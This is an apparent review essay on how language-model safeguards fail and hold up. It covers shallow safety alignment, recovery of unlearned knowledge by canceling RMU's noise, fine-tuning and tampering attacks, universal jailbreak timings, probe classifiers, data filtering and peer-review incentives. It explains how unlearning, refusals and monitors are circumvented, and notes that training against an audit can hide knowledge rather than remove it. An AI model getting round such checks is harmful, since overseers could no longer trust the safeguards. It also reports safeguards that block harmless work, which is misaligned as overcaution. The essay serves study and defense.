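The account did poorly as a safety check. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures how far apart a model's activations are on harmful and harmless requests. Across 14 models, this separation correlated only moderately with compliance (−0.55), and two models passed the check while complying with 97% and 100% of harmful requests. This could happen if a model still represents harm internally but no longer refuses harmful requests. Sending those two models some harmful requests would have revealed the problem, so that baseline test works better here than the internal measure.

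### Safety training in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed an account of safety training itself. (Xiangyu Qi also led the later retest of RepNoise and TAR.) They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared a safety-trained model with its pretrained version at every token. For request *x* and answer *y*, the difference at token *k* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

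D_k = Σ_v *p*(v) · log( *p*(v) / *q*(v) )

where *p*(v) and *q*(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and pretrained models give to each possible next token *v*, after *x* and the first *k* − 1 tokens of *y*. If the two models agree completely, D_k is 0. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

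A second experiment shows why training might stop there. Making the pretrained Llama-2-7B begin its answers with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to begin with a refusal.

The repairs based on this account are better evidence for it than the facts it explains, because many of those facts were already known, including several kinds of jailbreak and the speed of harmful fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary examples to preserve the model's usefulness.

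| Kind of attack | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer has already begun harmfully | 42–57% | 3–5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 37% | 18% |
| Sampling many answers | 55% | 11% |

The first row closely resembles the new training examples, so the other two are more informative. They show that the repair also helped against attacks that weren't in those examples, while making the model only slightly less useful. But attacks that optimize text usually target the opening of the answer, which the repair had made less decisive. An attacker who knew this could target something else. The repaired model also remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

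For companies that fine-tune models for customers, Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a different repair. It limits how far training can move the first few tokens by multiplying the ordinary gradient at token *t* by

w_t = 2 / (1 + ρ_t^β_t)

Here ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β_t sets how strict the limit is. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as before. With β_t = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls from 1 to 0.02 and training on that token nearly stops. With β_t = 0.1, the setting after the fifth token, the weight is still 0.89. After training on 100 harmful examples with this limit, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also learned a mathematics task slightly less well, with 37% accuracy instead of 42%. The limit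 can't protect models with open weights, because the attacker controls the training.

The account also implies that such a repair should fail against training that changes the rest of the answer. Consistent with this, *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) found that defenses enforcing a refusal in the first few tokens easily stopped two shallow fine-tuning attacks but did little against two deeper ones.

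Results on other models are mixed. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 on average 2.7 times as strongly as standard training across three models. It also made the models more robust to harmful openings. The method in *ShallowDefend* (2026) extended protection much deeper into the answer on Llama but only slightly deeper on Qwen3.

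### What RMU covers up

In *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) spent a few days comparing the activations of Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models diverged sharply at the layer that RMU targets. The change looked like little more than the fixed noise that RMU's training adds, so canceling that noise should restore the knowledge.

The intervention restored about 71% of the accuracy the unlearned model had lost in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU also has a deeper effect, perhaps because it repurposes some neurons, but their checks of that idea were inconclusive. In biology, the apparent deeper effect may mostly have reflected the limits of a first attempt, since Łucki and colleagues later recovered essentially all of the lost accuracy in a similar way.

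By contrast, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested RMU only with prompts and rated it as robust. The two findings are compatible because they concern different attackers. One of RMU's developers replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the original RMU paper had mostly considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and can apply unlearning afterward. The internal analysis also supported a prediction about open weights, which the prompt tests couldn't do.

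In 2026, another researcher repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and extended it to other methods in *Probing Knowledge Recovery in Unlearned Models*. The paper reports that canceling the noise recovered 57% of the gap for RMU and 61% for a variant. Random directions produced no significant recovery, so the test itself is less likely to have taught the model the answers, a problem Feng and colleagues suspected in some recovery attacks. The account fit other methods less well. The NPO model recovered 64% of the gap but still produced incoherent text, and two other methods showed no confirmed recovery.

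The researcher also read what the RMU models wrote for a small sample of questions on which their answers had changed. In 40% to 47% of the texts, the reasoning supported the correct answer. For questions the models had answered correctly all along, the figure was only 60% to 63%, so the unlearned models were the source of much of the incoherence. The noise account predicts the recovery of benchmark accuracy better than that of usable knowledge.

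### Eleven attacks and a few dimensions

If different attacks exploit the same weakness, a tester might not need to run them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods and nine safety-tuned models against eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version of four of the unlearning methods. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70%.

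| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The unlearning score rises as a model loses hazardous knowledge and falls as it loses general ability, with 1 as the ideal. RR, the method behind Circuit Breakers, scored best, and prompt attacks hardly changed its score, but tampering restored nearly all the hazardous knowledge. TAR held up better against tampering only because it had left the model barely able to write fluently.

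To see how the attacks were related, Che and colleagues made a table *A* with a row for each of 65 unlearned models (several versions per method) and a column for each attack. Each entry was the rise in hazardous-biology accuracy under that attack. They subtracted the column averages, gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores, and applied principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used for capability benchmarks. With three components, the approximation is

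A_ij ≈ s_i1 · v_1j + s_i2 · v_2j + s_i3 · v_3j

The *v* terms are three patterns across the attacks, shared by all models, and the *s* terms are model *i*'s three scores. The formula captured 89% of the variation. Once a tester has estimated a model's three scores from a few well-chosen attacks, the formula roughly predicts that model's results on the other attacks.

The 89% comes from 65 models that were all built from one base model, and many were successive versions from the same training run. The researchers also didn't rescale the columns, so attacks with large effects, such as harmful fine-tuning, count for more. For jailbreaks, three components explained 96%, but that figure comes from only nine models. Centering nine rows leaves at most eight components, so the largest three must explain at least 37.5% even if the attacks have nothing in common.

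The predictions for new attacks are stronger evidence. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that most of the researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of how badly a model might do against unknown prompts. Some milder forms of tampering, including further training on harmless text, also correlated with the hidden attack's success. In the jailbreak results, tampering did not clearly correlate with the success of the five prompt attacks, which is unsurprising with only nine models.

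The correlations allow prediction without much explanation. They suggest that the attacks exploit related mechanisms but don't identify those mechanisms, a task Che and colleagues leave to future work.

### Accounts that did not protect and protection without an account

A defense based on what happens inside a model can still fail against an attacker who adapts. Circuit Breakers disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, but the adaptive attack in Nasr and colleagues' retest succeeded every time. The four loss templates for fine-tuning defenses also target specific internal changes, and their assumptions implied that protection would erode as the weights moved. LUNAR, an unlearning method that redirects activations, failed much as RMU did. In *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* (2026), a researcher with access to both the original and unlearned weights found that LUNAR's change was almost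 one-dimensional, and canceling it restored every forgotten answer in the test.

Adversarial training for image classifiers is the opposite case. Madry and colleagues did not need a full account of why small changes fool a network, because a method that withstands strong attacks is worth keeping even if nobody can explain it. Researchers were already using a related method on language models when *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined how it changes the refusal direction.

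Explanations that come after the result are easier to find and less reliable. Explaining a known jailbreak is only accommodation in Lakatos's sense, which means fitting a theory to a known result instead of predicting a new one. Arditi and colleagues showed that one optimized jailbreak suppresses the refusal direction, but they note that they studied only that attack on one small model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a wider problem, in which disabling part of a model suppresses a behavior on the test set but the finding doesn't hold on different data.

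### Predictions made before the attack

Two papers from August 2026 measure unlearned models first and attack them afterward. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, start from the fact that training can change a weight only if the training text activates its input. If unlearning alters weights that matter for the forget set but are nearly silent on the retain set, relearning on retain-set text should leave those alterations alone. For a weight *W_ij* with input *j*, let *f_j* and *r_j* be the typical size of that input on the forget and retain sets. The importance of the weight to each set is

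F_ij = |W_ij| · f_j / r_j and R_ij = |W_ij| · r_j / f_j

The score is cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*), where *D* holds the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights. It is high when the changes fall mainly on weights that matter for the forget set.

Across 30 unlearned models that still worked normally, higher scores went with less later recovery (rank correlation −0.78). An older predictor, the total distance the weights had moved, had a weaker correlation of −0.36. Chen and colleagues also used their account to design an unlearning method, which could have made the test circular. Without that method's models, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for the distance.

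Removing weights that serve the forget set reduced recovery as intended, but the method's strictest version lowered general-knowledge accuracy from 79% to 67% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to the account, the method is also vulnerable to an attacker with forget-set text, who can reactivate the silent inputs. With the strictest version on the larger of two Llama models, recovery was nearly three times as large when the attacker used both the forget and retain sets as when they used the retain set alone. The score is also poor at ranking methods such as NPO and RMU, which spread small changes over many weights.

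*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks in the activations for traces of facts that a model was meant to forget. The audit translates the middle and later layers into likely words and checks whether a forgotten author's name is among the top ten, even though the model doesn't write it. A score of 0 matches a model that never saw the forget set, and 1 matches the original model. The median score over 398 public unlearned models was 0.69.

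They then retrained a sample of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher audit scores recovered more (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer training steps (−0.70). But among models that had passed the usual forgetting test, where an extra warning would be most useful, the correlation with recovery was only 0.18. The audit did not predict which facts would return, scoring 0.504 on that task, where 0.5 is chance.

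Song and colleagues also tried to fix incomplete deletion by training models to lower their audit scores. The average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. A separate measure of how deeply the facts had been deleted hardly changed. Training had made the traces harder for the audit to find without removing the facts. The same could happen if developers choose a defense's settings by an internal measure and then report that measure as evidence that the defense works.

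## Have AI systems become harder to misuse although published defenses keep failing?

Most of the published defenses described so far failed once other researchers tested them properly. Yet people who attack commercial chatbots for a living report that some now take hours to break instead of minutes. Both can be true because companies combine several safeguards and keep repairing them, and because "harder to misuse" has more than one meaning.

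### The argument that research is making no progress

After ten years, researchers have still largely not solved a small, precisely defined problem in image classifiers. Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made things worse and that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. They list seven difficulties, most of which affect all three fields.

| Difficulty | Image classifiers | Language models | Fields affected |
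| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defining success | The wrong label | A "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition | All three |
| Bounding the attack | Pixel changes up to ε | Any text, and sometimes any change to the weights | All three |
| Delimiting the data | Separate, labeled pictures | Overlapping text from across the web, mostly undisclosed | Unlearning |
| Searching for attacks | Programs follow the gradient | Programs search poorly, and people often do better | All three |
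| Building principled defenses | Proofs and adversarial training | Training on known attacks, filters and other improvised methods | All three |
| Measuring harm and usefulness | Accuracy on a test set | Fallible judges and an open-ended range of tasks | All three |
| Reproducing results | Known models and data | Closed models that change without notice | Jailbreaks |

Several of the other difficulties arise because jailbreaks have no bound. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog doesn't count as fooling a classifier, so an image attacker has to stay close to the original, and ε sets how close. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, because the harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Researchers therefore allow any prompt, which leaves them without a common standard of difficulty for comparing defenses. Some successful attacks don't reveal a weakness, such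 as getting a model to repeat harmful text the user has just supplied.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached similar conclusions independently. They define a model's vulnerability at input *x* as the largest change in its output that an attacker can cause:

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d( f(x), f(x̃) )

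Here *f* is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and *d* measures how different two outputs are. Any known attack gives a lower bound on δ*, and a proof of robustness gives an upper bound. Researchers can often get both for small image models, though the gap between them may be wide. For language models, the lower bound is unreliable because automated attacks are weak, proofs are extremely hard to obtain at that size, and even *d* depends on a judge's opinion of what is harmful.

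A standard check on image attacks also doesn't work for text. An attacker who can change the whole image should always succeed, so a failure means the test is faulty. Automated attacks on text often fail even with no limit on the prompt, so a failure could mean either a strong defense or a poor search for prompts.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend that each paper ask a smaller question instead of trying to cover all of safety. Researchers could test one kind of harm at a time, because a benchmark that mixes copyright violations with other harms will rate a model as less robust if its developer never tried to stop it from reproducing copyrighted text. They could also state how much computing power the attacker has, and work on open models, where others can rerun the experiments, instead of competing for the highest success rate against a commercial product.

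Industry has begun to work on definitions too. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale rates a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope, and how easy it is to deploy. A shared scale would at least stop people from counting a rude answer and usable help with a weapon as equal successes.

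### Four objections and how well the answers hold up

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their own argument, including that the problems look harder only because researchers now work on real security instead of a simplified version. They reply that researchers who can't solve a carefully limited problem are unlikely to solve the full one, and that limited problems at least make progress measurable. The history of image classifiers partly supports them, since adversarial training came out of such a problem. But the protection it gives doesn't extend to kinds of change that were absent from the training.

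Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because an image classifier has to recognize every picture of a cat, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers, such as instructions for explosives, in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that people can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They also doubt defenses that look for signs of harm in a model's activations, because similar detectors for images failed against attackers who adapted.

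Companies might also make failures unlikely by layering imperfect safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers have clearly protected users, but they object that a system's complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous tests of its strength. They add that security in other fields has suffered when outsiders could not examine products.

The last objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be generally true in the average case, but that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still give harmful answers under attack. There is now more new evidence for this objection than for the others. Schwinn and colleagues cited the argument in February 2025, before most of the measurements below existed.

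### Seven hours instead of ten minutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading AI companies by attacking them. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. A user could rely on one of these through all the steps of a long project. The testers record how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes the model comply at a high rate.

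AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The answers these jailbreaks produce are almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

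AISI's Xander Davies calls the time an attack takes "a pretty rough metric". In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) presents the same comparison and says his team is working on better measures. The comparison covers only two systems and one team of attackers, and the 10-minute figure mainly shows that the first company had not fixed a known weakness. A novice would probably need far longer than an expert to break either system, and a compliant answer may still be wrong or too technical for them to use.

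Davies reports that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve. If the time needed to break a system stayed at seven hours for several years, the defenses would have improved a great deal just to keep up with the attacks, but a real attacker with the newest methods would find the system no harder to break than before.

Davies's measurements and Rando and colleagues' argument concern different quantities. Let p(a) be the success rate of attack *a* on a given system.

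| Quantity | Definition | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average case | The mean of p(a) over some collection of attacks | How often a typical attempt works |
| Worst case | The maximum of p(a) over all possible attacks | What the best attack can achieve |
| Attacker's cost | The least effort that finds an attack with p(a) above a chosen level | How hard it is to get a working attack |

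In AISI's comparison, the worst case hardly changed, since testers found a universal jailbreak for both systems, but the effort needed to find one rose about fortyfold. Rando and colleagues are right that the system can still be broken, but choosing between average-case and worst-case measures leaves out how much effort breaking it takes.

Even when a universal jailbreak takes more effort to find, once someone publishes it, the next attacker can use it with almost no effort, as in the 10-minute case. Misuse stays hard only if the company finds the attack and blocks it quickly, which it can't do in downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

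### Why protection is so uneven

In an example Davies gives, one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards on the same day that users post harmful answers from the same model. Among recent models from different companies, the time needed to break a model on the same subject ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

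Some safeguards cover only certain subjects. A company may train a monitoring model to recognize biological misuse but have nothing comparable for fraud. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to protect, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people. Even within a protected subject, AISI found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models have been only slightly better at resisting attacks, although researchers once hoped that smarter models would see through them. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan. A straight line based on GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The advantage of more capable models was small compared with the fortyfold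 gap between the two systems.

Davies concludes that the gains came from effort and investment. The weak correlation shows only that capability explains little. The model that was 30 times harder to break on one subject than on others is stronger evidence for the conclusion. Its general capability was the same in both tests, so something specific to the subject must have made the difference. The extra safeguards are the most likely explanation, though the small number of legitimate biology requests in the restricted area may also have helped.

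### Classifiers and probes in commercial systems

AISI links the gains to better safety training, real-time monitoring, and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. Monitoring usually relies on classifiers, which work like the filters that failed in the retest of twelve defenses, but companies have spent much more on the classifiers. Two obstacles to using them are the cost of running a second model on every message and the number of harmless requests it blocks.

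In early 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published similar ways to reduce the cost. Both use activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations of the main model as it works. The main model computes these activations anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run. The probe checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive classifier. If the probe costs c₁ per exchange, the second stage costs c₂, and the probe passes on a share *p* of exchanges, the average cost is

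c₁ + p · c₂

In Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, *p*, the share of traffic passed to the second stage, is about 5.5%. Anthropic reports that the whole system uses a fortieth of the computing power of a classifier that reads every exchange. Passing on 5.5% of the traffic would by itself reduce computing power by a factor of about 18, so the second stage must also use less per exchange than the classifier it replaced.

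Anthropic's earlier system checked questions and answers separately. Attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model give an answer that made sense only alongside the question. The company therefore trained a classifier to read both together. In attack tests, this cut the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand queries from 0.019 to 0.009. The final system with probes lowered it to 0.005, or one in 200,000 queries. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the attacks and found no universal jailbreak.

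The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% before, which is far less than most of the published filters refuse. The rates of serious weaknesses are less certain. Finding even ten weaknesses at a rate of one per 200,000 queries would take about two million queries. Unless the testers sent that many, the last improvement is based on only a few discoveries and could be partly due to chance.

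Anthropic also published ablations, in which removing either of two training techniques roughly tripled the attack success rate. One technique averages the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd word doesn't raise an alarm. The other gives more weight to the passages that the probe scores as most clearly harmful. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

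Google DeepMind worked on a different weakness in its probes, which check only what the user sends. Simple versions failed when a short harmful passage was hidden in a very long text. Suppose a probe gives 50 harmful tokens a score of 10 and the other 99,950 tokens a score of 0. The average is 0.005, which looks harmless. If the probe averages over short windows and takes the highest result, the score is still 10. In Google DeepMind's tests, a probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in long texts, while the best new design missed 3% without training on long texts. That design performed about as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. These tests concerned cyberattacks, and known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tried.

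Two companies arrived at nearly the same design, which is some evidence that the idea works outside one laboratory. But probes also resemble the image detectors that failed in 2017 once attackers could follow the gradient through both the classifier and the detector. Ordinary customers can't do this because the company keeps the weights secret, but that protection may disappear if the weights leak. Attacks that don't need the weights are also improving. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If machines can take over the search for jailbreaks, hours of expert time will become a poorer measure of how hard an attack is.

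### What tests in 2026 found

In AISI's most recent timed test, experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's April 2026 system card. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks with tools. The 2025 test took a similar seven hours, but it concerned biology, and the attackers had gained experience by the time they tested GPT-5.5, so the two figures don't show that progress has stopped.

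AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the system card by the security site Penligent. OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

A different test of the released model gave a more favorable result. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks tested. This is compatible with AISI's findings, because OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses AISI found before launch and because FAR.AI's result covers only the attacks and effort in its test. All four models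 faced identical conditions, so the differences between them are informative even if none is secure in the worst case.

At the other extreme, FAR.AI found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. The developer had not blocked even a known attack, so this failure doesn't show how well good safeguards can work.

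Companies' own tests mostly measure the average case. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold. These results don't show how long an expert would need to find a request that GPT-6 Astra doesn't refuse.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and companies can suspend suspicious accounts. The low rate is therefore most useful when the company notices repeated attempts.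 OpenAI's enforcement system for GPT-5.5 includes automated and sometimes human review of accounts that cross a risk threshold.

Stronger protection can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they interfere with harmless work. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The increase in blocking could come from better detection, a stricter rule about what to block, or both, so it doesn't alone show that the classifier became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

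### How much time better safeguards buy

AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. As training methods improve, building a model with any given ability becomes cheaper, and eventually someone will release one without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can delay the spread of a dangerous ability. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can, for example, use the same ability to find and fix software weaknesses.

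Safeguards on closed models may delay misuse only briefly. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would have delayed attackers seeking those abilities by only about that long, unless the open models had working safeguards of their own.

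People can also use guarded models to improve unguarded ones. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), researchers trained open-weight models on a stronger model's answers to harmless questions in a related field. On eight chemical weapons tasks, this closed about 39% of the performance gap between the open model and a jailbroken version of the stronger one, and up to 71% when the answers came from a newer model. A classifier that checks for harmful answers can catch little of this, because each answer is harmless.

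### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Filtering the pretraining data is one of the few safeguards that could last in an open-weight model. Further training often restores knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, but if a model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after a multi-stage filter had removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times more than earlier defenses applied after pretraining, and showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore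 protects less when the material is easy to find and the model can read it.

Removing whole documents also throws away harmless text and leaves dangerous sentences in documents that pass the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. The model is either not trained to predict those tokens or is given a placeholder in their place. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the knowledge to keep, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

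Filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. The benefit of token filtering also grew with scale. The largest token-filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered one to reach a given level on medical text, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The token-filtered model was also ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that mostly hides knowledge.

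These models are small by current standards, and medical text is easier to recognize than research that can serve both medicine and weapons. A larger model might infer the missing knowledge from the few passages the filter misses. Developers also have to choose what to filter before an expensive training run, so they can't use the method to repair a model they have already released.

The results on durability are also mixed. In October 2026, AISI assessed filtering in open-weight protein models, which process biological sequences. It judged the filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". This is a reason not to assume that the durability one study found in language models over 10,000 steps will carry over to other models and attackers, though it doesn't refute that study's result.

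### What outsiders can learn from a closed system

Filtered open-weight models have an advantage for research because anyone can attack them and publish the results. The strongest commercial systems are closed, and their developers change many things at once. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used new safety training, improved how its safeguards handle evidence spread over several conversations, and applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as much more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor but does not say how much each change contributed. An outside tester who finds the system harder to break can't tell which changes to copy.

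Developers sometimes reveal which layer worked. In the biology tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts got harmful answers out of the model, but a separate classifier detected the relevant jailbreaks. The final system blocked all the serious jailbreaks that the testers had found and verified. This is useful evidence for adding a classifier, but it is a static test because the company already knew about those attacks. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for unknown universal jailbreaks, which few outside researchers could afford to repeat.

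Even a government tester with special access can't always check whether a fix works. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them and supplied a new version. A configuration error in that version kept AISI from verifying whether the final safeguards worked.

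## What could reviewers ask for and reward?

Outside researchers rarely get full access to the strongest commercial systems, but they can test published methods. Peer reviewers help decide which methods get noticed. In machine learning, much of this reviewing happens at large yearly conferences such as NeurIPS. Authors submit a paper by a deadline, a few volunteers score it, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends whether to accept it. Acceptance helps researchers get degrees, jobs and grants, so they have good reason to produce whatever reviewers reward.

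### How reviewing can favor churn

NeurIPS has measured how consistent its decisions are. In 2014, two separate committees reviewed the same 166 submissions and disagreed on 43 of them. Each committee accepted less than a quarter of the papers, so each rejected more than half of those the other accepted. A repeat in 2021 with 882 papers gave a similar result. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later found no correlation between reviewers' scores for the accepted papers and the papers' citations seven years later. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at picking out good ones.

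Noisy acceptance decisions favor researchers who submit more papers. Suppose a researcher can spend a year on one careful defense paper with a 40% chance of acceptance, or on three quick ones with a 20% chance each. The quick papers average 0.6 acceptances in total, and the careful one averages 0.4. These numbers are invented, but quick papers yield more acceptances whenever extra care raises the chance of acceptance by a smaller factor than it cuts the number of papers.

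Reviewers can also favor positive results. In a 2010 trial in medicine, Gwendolyn Emerson and others sent more than 200 reviewers one of two versions of an invented paper. The methods were identical, but one version reported a difference between two treatments and the other reported none. About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other. Reviewers also found more of the errors planted in the paper when it reported no difference. Machine learning reviewers may behave differently, but a careful paper showing that a defense adds nothing could face the same bias.

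The organizers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge write, from experience rather than measurement, that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward studies that propose no new design and beat no record. Under NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines, however, new insight into existing methods is worth as much as a new method, so a reviewer who rejects a good retest only because it proposes nothing new is going against the guidelines.

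Reviewers also have little time. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* explains that authors could not always answer objections that area chairs raised late, because allowing it fairly would have added weeks and disrupted the planning of the conference. A reviewer on that schedule can notice that a paper tried only one learning rate, but can hardly run the 72 attacks that Zloczower and colleagues used to test six defenses.

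### More papers, and a cap

NeurIPS's main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or 24.5%. The pressure extends to arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post papers before or without peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own count.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
| --- | --- |
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
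| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took eight years, and the second took two. Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools that speed up some research tasks. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, in every subject. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September but only 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. One month of data can't show how many papers would have been submitted without the cap.

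Avasthi (2026) objects that the policy ties the amount of science entering the record to the time volunteer moderators have. The cap also has a weakness against churn, because it slows down the most prolific submitters but still lets twenty teams post twenty defenses that beat each other on the same benchmark.

### Matching claims to evidence

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts submissions all year and judges them on whether accurate and convincing evidence supports their claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* describes the first criterion as more important. When the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or reduce their claims. TMLR's review format requires each reviewer to answer yes or no on whether the evidence supports the claims, and to explain the answer.

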